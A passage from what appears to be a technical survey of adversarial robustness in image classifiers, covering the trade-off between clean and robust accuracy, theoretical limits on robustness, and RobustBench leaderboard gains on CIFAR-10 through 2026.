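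The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. Mądry and colleagues had instead compared the output on the attacked image with the true label. Because the second term in TRADES contains no label, it also works on unlabelled images. The constant $1/\lambda$ sets the weight given to robustness.

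| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

At first, robustness rises much faster than clean accuracy falls. Raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point under attack and lowers clean accuracy by two. A defender at the bottom of the table cannot gain much more robustness by sacrificing more clean accuracy. On MNIST, the same range of settings lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

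With a larger network, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD and 84.9% on clean images. Its accuracy was almost ten points higher than the 2017 network's under PGD and about two points lower on clean images. The method also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries.

Zhang and colleagues gave another example of an unavoidable trade-off. They cut a line into strips as wide as the attacker's budget and gave neighbouring strips opposite labels. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can always push a point into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. The classes touch in this example and overlap in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, so the natural reply was to check whether classes of real images do either.

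### Whether real images force a choice

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. On MNIST it was 0.737, compared with a budget of 0.1. They found that two other datasets were also well separated after removing a few duplicate or very noisy images.

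When classes are this far apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate on both original and attacked images. One such classifier assigns each picture to the class containing the nearest possible genuine image. An attacked CIFAR-10 cat is at most 0.031 from the original cat picture and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any picture of another class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification.

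That conclusion is right about these collections, but it is weaker than it seems. Two pictures easily count as 0.212 apart, because only one of their 3,072 values has to differ by that much. Building the perfect classifier would also require every possible picture in each class. With a finite training set, a new picture of a cat may be no closer to the training pictures of cats than to those of dogs. The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not whether anyone can find it from the available data.

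Their experiments suggest that finding it is the hard part. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked *training* images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. On clean images it scored 99.8% in training and 83.5% on the test. The network had the capacity to be accurate and robust on the pictures it knew, and failed to carry this over to new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of the most robust TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged. With plain adversarial training, dropout helped only the clean score. (These figures come from ten steps of PGD, a fairly weak test.)

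Raghunathan and colleagues explained the surprising fact that training on extra, correctly labeled examples, such as attacked images, can make a model less accurate on ordinary images. Their explanation applies even to a model that only adds up weighted inputs.

Suppose the correct answer always equals input $a$, and input $b$ is irrelevant. The learner's training examples all have both inputs at zero. It picks the smallest weights that fit, so it gives both inputs a weight of 0. Adding a correct example with $a=1$, $b=1$ and the answer 1 changes both weights to one half. This moves the weight on $a$ closer to its correct value of 1, but moves the weight on $b$ away from its correct value of 0. If $b$ varies much more than $a$ in the test data, with a variance of 10 instead of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25\times1+0.25\times10=2.75$. With enough varied examples, the learner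 would find both weights exactly, and the added error would disappear.

On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen something closer to the opposite, especially on MNIST, where adversarial training helped clean accuracy when images were scarce and hurt it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis that could reconcile these results. In it, the gap first widens with more data and then closes, provided the allowed perturbation is small.

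Their remedy was to have an ordinary network label 500,000 extra pictures and then run adversarial training on all the data. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. Under a strict trade-off, one of the two would have fallen. But an ordinary network given the same extra pictures reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so a gap of 4.6 points remained.

Training networks to withstand small rotations and shifts of the picture slightly improved clean accuracy, from 94.6% to about 95%. Resisting an attacker therefore does not always reduce accuracy, and the loss on CIFAR-10 depends at least partly on the pixel changes that the Lp setting allows.

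The most recent theory also supports the view that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems with no restriction on the classifier's shape. They proved that the boundary of the best robust classifier stays close to that of the most accurate one. The distance is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or to $\epsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is smooth. The conflict that earlier theorists found in simple classifiers, such as linear ones, comes partly from the limited shapes those classifiers can take.

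For finite data, though, the number of examples the guarantee requires grows like $\epsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits. Real images are much more regular than the theorem assumes, so they may need far fewer examples, but the theorem can't be used to work out how many would be enough. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

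### Using two networks at once

Combining an accurate network with a robust one may be simpler than training a third that is both. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines two such networks without further training. Its classifier takes a weighted average of their probabilities, with a weight $\alpha$ of at least one half on the robust network.

MixedNUTS depends on how confident each network is. An ordinary network is extremely confident even when an attack has made it misclassify an image. A robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, whether or not the image has been attacked. MixedNUTS therefore treats the ordinary network's output as a probability of 100% for one class. It chooses the robust network's class instead only if the robust network's probability for that class exceeds its probability for the ordinary network's class by more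 than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

With $\alpha=0.6$, the required gap is about 0.67. Suppose that, for a clean picture of a cat, the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 40%, while the ordinary network predicts "cat". The combined score is $0.4+0.6\times0.4=0.64$ for "cat" and $0.6\times0.5=0.30$ for "dog", so the combined prediction is correct. Now suppose an attack makes the ordinary network predict "dog", while the robust network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%. "Cat" scores 0.54 and "dog" 0.43, so the combined prediction is still correct.

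Bai and colleagues make this work more often by adjusting the robust network's scores so that confident answers become more confident and hesitant ones more hesitant. The adjustment has three parameters, and a laptop can find good values within ten seconds once an attack has been run on a small set of images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the combination gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust network and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy.

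Treating one network's output as all or nothing masks its gradient, so Bai and colleagues designed attacks to get around this. RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 model with 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. The robust figure comes from their own attack, which was slightly stronger than AutoAttack, under which the model had 70.08% accuracy. The single networks ranked just above it have about 93% clean accuracy and 71% to 72% robust accuracy.

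Much of the lost accuracy can therefore be recovered after training by combining an ordinary network with a robust one. This does not improve the robust score, because once an attack has fooled the ordinary network, the right answer has to come from the robust one.

### How large the loss is across the field

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench.

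The size of the gap depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. Bunzel compared robust models with the best model on public accuracy leaderboards, the median model, and the median of the top ten, with and without models trained on extra data. He also used the best model from the year each robust model came out. He then looked up the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust one, to separate the effect of adversarial training from the effect of network design.

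No such figure existed for 94 of the 184 models he could match, so he used the figure for a related design. For example, he used the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10, in place of WideResNet-70-16, a very large network popular in robustness research. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with the number of exact matches in brackets.

| Test and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to same or similar design | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
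|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) | 17.9 |

The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10 but matter more on CIFAR-100, where the true gap is uncertain because there are only ten exact matches. The ordinary accuracies also come from different papers and training recipes. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the older of two published recipes, and on CIFAR-10 about a quarter of the robust models had extra data that the matched ordinary networks lacked. Both differences probably make the loss of ordinary accuracy look smaller than it is.

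These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at the L-infinity budget average 93.65% on clean images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100 the top ten are still 21 points behind. (Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, which puts MeanSparse first on CIFAR-100 with 44.78%. A stronger attack has since reduced that to 42.25%, and RobustBench now ranks it second.)

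### Why few people use robust models, and what this has to do with the stall

Bai and colleagues wrote that companies rarely deploy robust models because of the loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues argued that a self-driving car meets ordinary street signs constantly and tampered ones hardly ever, so its designers will be tempted to choose the more accurate network. Neither group surveyed companies, but when tampered signs are that rare, even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary signs can cause more errors than robustness prevents.

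The ordinary network of Raghunathan and colleagues scored 95.2% on clean images and 0.8% on attacked ones, while their adversarially trained network scored 87.3% and 45.8%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust network is better only when more than about 15% of images are attacked. With their extra data, the threshold falls to under 6%. MixedNUTS has a threshold of about 6% against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which scores 99.5% on clean images, even if that model fails on every attacked image. Few applications face that many attacks. The calculation changes when a successful attack is much more harmful than an ordinary mistake, as in a filter for malicious material, but for most users the loss of accuracy is enough reason not to use a robust network.

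The loss of ordinary accuracy is a much weaker explanation for the stall in the robustness record. For any one network and training set, a defender does have to trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but both have risen over the years. The third-ranked model on RobustBench in April 2026 had 93.1% clean accuracy and 71.6% robust accuracy. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, it has roughly half the natural error of the 2017 network (6.9%, down from 12.7%) and half the boundary error (21.5%, down from 43.3% under AutoAttack).

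Most of the remaining error is boundary error, which comes from images that this model classifies correctly until an attacker changes them. These make up 21.5% of images, so correcting every mistake on clean images without reducing boundary error would raise robust accuracy only to 78.5%.

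## Mathematical arguments that robustness is hard, 2018 to 2026

Boundary errors may be unavoidable however a classifier is trained. Since 2018, theorists have proved that on certain problems a classifier with even a few ordinary errors must have adversarial examples almost everywhere. They have also found problems where robustness takes far more data, computing time or parameters than ordinary accuracy. The theorems are correct, so the dispute is about whether photographs resemble the problems in them.

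### Why errors are close by in high dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD restricted to the sphere still found mistakes, and on the inner sphere the nearest one was on average 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

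The proposed explanation is concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds a modest share of the points lies close to nearly all the rest. The normal distribution gives the cleanest numbers. Suppose every input is an independent normal draw with standard deviation 1, and write $\Phi(a)$ for the probability that one such draw falls below $a$. If a classifier is wrong on a region $E$ with probability $\Phi(a)$, and $E_\eta$ contains every point within distance $\eta$ of that region, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

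$$P(E_\eta)\ \ge\ \Phi(a+\eta)$$

An error rate of 1% corresponds to $a=-2.33$. Setting $\eta=2.33$ gives $\Phi(0)$, or 50%, so at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error. At least 99% lie within twice that distance. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical point is $\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 55$ standard deviations from the centre, so a change of 2.33 is only about 4% of its length. With ten inputs, the typical length would be only about 3, and the same change would be about three quarters of it.

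The proof uses the fact that, for normally distributed data, the hardest error region to reach is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The data have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, however many dimensions there are, so the boundary of a half-space containing 1% of the points is always 2.33 from the centre. Any other error region containing 1% of the points is at least as easy to reach.

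Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar result for their spheres, where the average distance to an error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the theoretical limit. So on this problem, a classifier can become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and such a classifier exists for the spheres. A simple network that squares its inputs learned it when given unlimited training points. With only a million points, the same network learned a boundary in which 325 of the 500 axes had the wrong length, and it had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) then described a different method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly, with or without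 an attack, from a modest amount of data. Much of the vulnerability, even on the problem that inspired the theory, came from the way neural networks learn.

### From spheres to pictures

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for the cube of all possible images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, compared with spreading it evenly over the cube. For any class that the classifier assigns to at most half the cube, a random image of that class is either already an error or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

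$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

At an L2 budget of 0.5, common for CIFAR-10, this equals $1-0.066\,U$. If $U=1$, at least 93% of images are vulnerable for any classifier, but $U=1$ means that the "cats" are pure noise, with every pixel value equally likely. Real pictures of cats occupy a vastly smaller part of the cube than a sixteenth, and any class that occupies less than a sixteenth has a $U$ above 16, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

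The same formula applies to L-infinity. At 8/255 it gives roughly $1-5U$, which is negative for every possible class, so the theorem places no limit on robustness on the standard benchmark. Shafahi and colleagues noted this weakness and showed that a better proof would not help much, because some regions of the cube grow as slowly under L-infinity changes as the bound allows.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generative model turns normally distributed numbers into images, instead of working with the cube. Nearby numbers then produce nearby images, so the Gaussian inequality also applies to images. They fitted such a model to CIFAR-10 and calculated that a change of 10% of an image's length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of images. An adversarially trained network failed at changes of 0.2%, so the bound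 left room for a fifty-fold improvement.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved the most general result. It showed that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier with a fixed share of ordinary errors if the input space has concentration of measure, but left open whether images form such a space.

High dimension alone does not determine how hard robust classification is. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's L2 norm, so the enlarged digits are no harder to classify robustly. CIFAR-10 images have almost as many inputs as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,072 and 3,136), yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training.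 Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the limit on robustness is lower for more varied images, but they could not calculate it for real data.

### Measuring the concentration of real images

Other researchers found a way to measure concentration in a set of images. If a classifier is wrong on exactly a region that holds, say, 5% of the images, an attack can also make it wrong on every image within the budget of that region. If some region of that size grows only a little when those images are added, concentration of measure does not rule out a robust classifier.

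In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues searched for such regions in CIFAR-10. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the best region they found grew from 5.94% of test images to 18.13%. When they allowed roughly as many ordinary errors as the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues made, the error rate under attack was 29%, compared with 53% for that network.

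Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found a region that grew only from 5.22% to 6.28%. They searched among half-spaces and favoured directions in which the images vary a lot, because a small perturbation moves few images across a boundary in such a direction. For example, suppose a classifier is wrong only on the brightest 5% of pictures. An attacker limited to 8/255 can raise a picture's average brightness by at most about 3% of the full range, so only pictures that were already nearly bright enough can be made to fool the classifier. On artificial normal data, where the exact answer is 84.13%, the method returned 84.18%.

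Concentration of measure allows a robust accuracy of at least 93.7% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, about 20 points above the record as of April 2026. This is good evidence against the geometric explanation, but it does not show how to build such a classifier, which would have to label every image outside its error region correctly.

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) objected that no real classifier would make such strange errors. Real classifiers fail more often on images that people also find ambiguous. Zhang and Evans scored ambiguity using human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images. An image's score is one minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% of people label an image "cat", its official label, and 25% label it "dog", the score is $1-0.70+0.25=0.55$.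 The average score was below 0.1 across all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the errors of leading robust models.

When Zhang and Evans required the error region to be at least that ambiguous, the highest robust accuracy they found was about 82%, for classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error. The best model at the time had 66% robust accuracy. They described 82% as the most one could hope for, but their search cannot establish a maximum, because a better search might find a region that grows less and so raise the figure. Prescott and colleagues had already raised the robust accuracy implied by the 2019 estimate in this way, from about 82% to 93.7%.

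Ambiguous images put some limit on robust accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that where classes overlap, the unavoidable error is larger under attack than without one. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) notes that human annotators disagree to some extent about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. Most of that disagreement is slight, though, since over 80% of test images score below 0.1 on a measure by Zhang and Evans. When they let one robust model skip the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

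Later theory has also moved away from the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that whether a robust classifier exists depends on whether the data occupy only a small volume of the input space. (They call this property "concentration", but it helps the defender, unlike concentration of measure, which helps the attacker.) *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) lists this result among the reasons to doubt the earlier theorems, and adds that those theorems never isolated the effect of input dimension. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves a new impossibility result for convolutional networks of any fixed depth and any width, but only with random weights. It explains why these networks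 are fragile before training, but leaves open whether training can make them robust.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training images may not contain enough information to identify it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or model. In its example, the two classes are normal distributions with opposite means. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples in this case, while robust learning needs a number that grows like $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

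A small calculation shows where the square root comes from. Each example has 3,072 inputs, and each input has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 7.4. The learner reverses the sign of every example from the second class, averages the examples from both classes and uses the result as its weights. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.5.

| Training examples | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
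|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2% |
| 11 | 99.9% | about 50% |
| 55 | over 99.9% | over 98% |

After one example, each weight is mostly noise. On a clean test point, the noise largely cancels across the 3,072 inputs, so the classifier does well. An attacker pushes every input against the sign of its weight, and gains as much from noisy weights as from useful ones. To resist this attack, the learner has to make each weight accurate, but averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by only $\sqrt{n}$. Reducing the noise from 7.4 times the size of the signal to the same size takes about 55 examples, or about $\sqrt{3{,}072}$.

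That is what one simple learner needs, and a better one might need fewer. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restated the theorem with explicit constants. If ordinary learning takes $n_0$ examples, any learner is close to guessing under attack when it has at most

$$n_0\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\log d}$$

examples. With the numbers above and $n_0=1$, this comes to 0.2 of an example, so the guarantee is empty for an image as small as CIFAR-10's. It takes about 145,000 inputs before the theorem rules out learning from even one. It proves that the requirement grows with the number of inputs, but cannot be used to calculate how many photographs a CIFAR-10 classifier needs.

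*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of training examples, there is a family of problems on which every learning algorithm given that many examples averages less than 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists and a linear classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy is easy to learn. The linear classifier is easy to learn because the label is always the sign of one particular input coordinate. A classifier that relies on that coordinate is not robust, so the learner also needs the other coordinates, and the training examples contain too little information about them.

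Photographs behave as this theory predicts, even though they are not normally distributed and nobody designed them to hide information. Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar gap in experiments on popular image collections. The adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues was far more robust on its training images than on test images, which is consistent with a shortage of data. Extra images also helped Raghunathan and colleagues a great deal. If the factor of 55 applied to CIFAR-10, it would need 2.75 million training images instead of its current 50,000.

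### Problems where finding the classifier takes too long

More data might not be enough if the search for a robust classifier takes too long. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) first shows that, if a robust classifier exists, a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it, leaving aside how long the search takes.

An exhaustive search illustrates the reasoning. Suppose one of $10^{100}$ candidate classifiers is robust. The number of examples needed to estimate every candidate's robust accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so about 47,000 examples are enough to estimate them all to within five points, with 99% confidence. But testing the candidates one by one would take longer than the age of the universe.

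Efficient algorithms can often find a good classifier, as gradient descent does when it trains an accurate network. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues constructed a problem in which a simple linear classifier is accurate on clean examples and the data contain enough information to identify a robust classifier. But no efficient algorithm can find the robust one if it learns only from averages over the data, as most forms of gradient descent do.

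Nobody knows how to test whether photographs contain a hidden structure like this. Adversarially trained networks reach high robust accuracy on their own training images, but that does not rule it out, since a large network can memorise those images. On the constructed problem, an efficient learner gains almost no robustness, whereas on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy rose from 44% to about 74%, so not all photographs are hard to classify robustly in this way. Some of the images that networks still fail on may be, but the theorem gives no way to estimate how many.

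### The law of robustness and the size of networks

The networks may also be too small to be robust. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by a function's Lipschitz constant $L$, the most its output can change per unit of L2 change in the input. A function with a small $L$ is smooth, so small changes to the input cannot change its output much.

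Their theorem has three main assumptions. The labels contain some random noise, the model fits the training labels more closely than that noise should allow, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them rarely strays far from its average. For a model with $p$ parameters trained on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, the conclusion is roughly

$$L\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

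if we leave out constants and logarithms. Fitting the labels at all takes about $n$ parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, which is $d$ times as many.

The proof starts with one smooth function chosen before the data. It fits the noise only if its outputs correlate with the random errors in the labels, and under isoperimetry the probability of this is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$, so $L$ has to be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which is the law.

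CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd\approx 154$ million. WideResNet-70-16 exceeds this with about 267 million parameters. The usual ImageNet task has about 1.28 million training photographs, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, so $nd$ is about 193 billion. The required number of parameters also grows with the training set, so a network large enough for CIFAR-10 could be too small for a much larger collection of images.

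These numbers show only how the requirement scales. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the constants, including a factor of $1/2^9$ in front of the square root. Even with the most favourable values for the other constants, the bound for CIFAR-10 exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters. Real images also fit the isoperimetry assumption poorly, because smooth quantities such as average brightness vary considerably between images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions of the law without this assumption, and the 2026 paper covers models with several outputs and further kinds of data, including examples that depend on one another.

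The law of robustness is consistent with the 2017 finding that very small networks collapse under adversarial training. But it can't predict robust accuracy on the leaderboard, because a large Lipschitz constant means only that the function is steep somewhere, which may be far from any test image.

### Minimum errors calculated from the images themselves

All these theorems depend on assumptions about the data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a method for finding the minimum error without such assumptions. If an attacker can turn a cat picture and a dog picture into the same image, no classifier can be right about both under attack. The minimum error therefore depends on how many such pairs can be formed without using any picture twice.

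Suppose a collection has ten cat pictures and ten dog pictures, and at most three confusable pairs can be formed without using a picture twice. Every classifier then makes at least three errors on the 20 attacked pictures, or 15%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves this minimum. The name "optimal transport" comes from the equivalent problem of moving each cat picture onto a different dog picture with as few moves as possible between pictures that are not confusable.

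The method originally handled two classes and counted errors. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) adapts it to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends it to more classes, where an attacker may be able to make three or more images identical at once. Its upper and lower bounds on the minimum error are nearly equal at the attack budgets researchers use. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the method to a family of losses.

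At 8/255, the minimum error for the CIFAR-10 training images is zero. An attacker can make two images identical only if they differ by no more than twice the budget, 16/255 or 0.063, at every pixel value. The closest pair of training images from different classes that Yang and colleagues found was 0.212 apart, so no such pair can be made identical until the budget reaches 0.106, or about 27/255. Prescott and colleagues described the L-infinity bounds from this method as close to zero and uninformative.

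The calculation shows that no conflict between the benchmark's own images forces a classifier to fail. But the minimum of zero applies only to that fixed collection. Among all the photographs that could have been in CIFAR-10, some images of cats and dogs may be much closer together than any in the sample.

### What human vision adds

Pal and colleagues began by observing that people are quite robust at visual tasks. If people can still name the object in nearly every attacked image, then a robust classifier exists, and any theorem that rules one out must rest on a false assumption about photographs. Fawzi and colleagues drew the same inference, writing that if human vision resists small changes, then no smooth generative model with a high-dimensional input can describe natural images.

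Human robustness is evidence only against theorems that say no robust classifier can exist. People do not learn to see from 50,000 tiny images, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to reproduce their visual system. Models could therefore still fail because they have too little data, because finding a robust classifier takes too long, or because the networks are too small. The argument also assumes that people resist the attacks that fool the best current models.

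### Which barriers could hold accuracy near 74%

A ceiling near 74% on robust accuracy would mean that every classifier must misclassify about a quarter of attacked images. Concentration of measure cannot explain such a ceiling, because it allows at least 93.7%. Overlap between the benchmark's images cannot explain it either, because it forces no errors at 8/255. Ambiguous labels must lower the ceiling somewhat, but even the pessimistic estimate puts it at 82%, eight points above the record.

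The most plausible of the mathematical explanations is that robustness requires more training examples. Each further gain would take more data than the last, so progress would appear to stall whenever datasets grew too slowly, even without a fixed ceiling on robust accuracy. Larger training sets may in turn need larger networks, as the law of robustness suggests, and computational hardness could make the last gains impractical. If a shortage of data is the main cause, robust accuracy should keep rising as researchers add suitable training images.

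## Where the leaderboard gains came from, 2017 to 2026

Since 2020, adding training images has raised robust accuracy more than any other change. Most of the evidence comes from RobustBench, which in April 2026 listed 98 CIFAR-10 models tested against the same attacks at a budget of 8/255. Many pairs of these models differ in only one or two respects.

### What the leaderboard accepts

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a site they set up to separate real progress from overestimated robustness. An earlier site had left all the testing to volunteers, who re-tested too few defences. The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself on every submitted model. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the team lists the lower score and ranks the model by it. The team also flags models on which AutoAttack may have failed.

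The rules exclude three kinds of defence:

- classifiers whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, such as those that round off pixel values;
- classifiers that make random choices, so that the same image can get a different label on each run;
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every image they label.

These designs often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust, and testing each one requires a custom attack. Croce and colleagues admitted that excluding them could bias the leaderboard, and promised to relax the rules once a reliable standard test existed. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), the bans on randomness and optimisation loops still applied in 2026, and all the competitive models relied on adversarial training. The leaderboard therefore shows how far adversarial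 training has come, but it would not show a stronger defence of an excluded kind.

RobustBench welcomes models with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, according to its documentation as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page. One such model on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. It classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

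### Thirty points, step by step

The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. The record rose to 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in October 2020 and 66.56% in March 2021. It did not rise again until 2023, when it reached 70.69% and later 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024, and their model was still first in April 2026. The record rose almost 22 points from 2017 to 2020, but only about 8 from 2020 to 2024.

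One higher result is missing from the leaderboard. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% under AutoAttack. (Their detailed results give 74.94%.)

The record-holders of 2019 to 2021 used extra photographs and the later ones used synthetic images, so the sequence of records mixes two kinds of data. The table instead shows the rise from 44% to 74% among models whose only photographs were the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. All are WideResNets, named by depth and width, so WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design.

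| Change | Network after the change | Robust accuracy | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% | |
| Early stopping and better settings, 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | 53.42% | 9.38 |
| Smoother activations, weight averaging and other training changes, 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | 56.82% | 3.40 |
| Larger network, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 0.32 |
| A million synthetic images and new data augmentation, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 7.06 |
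| 100 million synthetic images, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% | 1.90 |
| Better image generator, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 4.59 |
| Better images again and a smaller network, 2024 | WideResNet-82-8 | 71.59% | 0.90 |
| Larger network and longer training, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 2.12 |

The three steps from 2021 to 2023 that added or improved synthetic images account for 13.55 of the 29.67 points. These are differences between published models, and most steps also changed minor settings.

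The split also depends on the order of the changes, because a larger network helps more when it has more training images. One method, trained on the original images, gained only 1.35 points from replacing WideResNet-34-10 with 70-16. In four papers that used extra photographs or synthetic images, replacing 28-10, which is slightly smaller than 34-10, with 70-16 added between 2.3 and 3.5 points. Larger networks therefore eventually contributed more than the 0.32 points shown in the table.

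### Stopping early and training more smoothly

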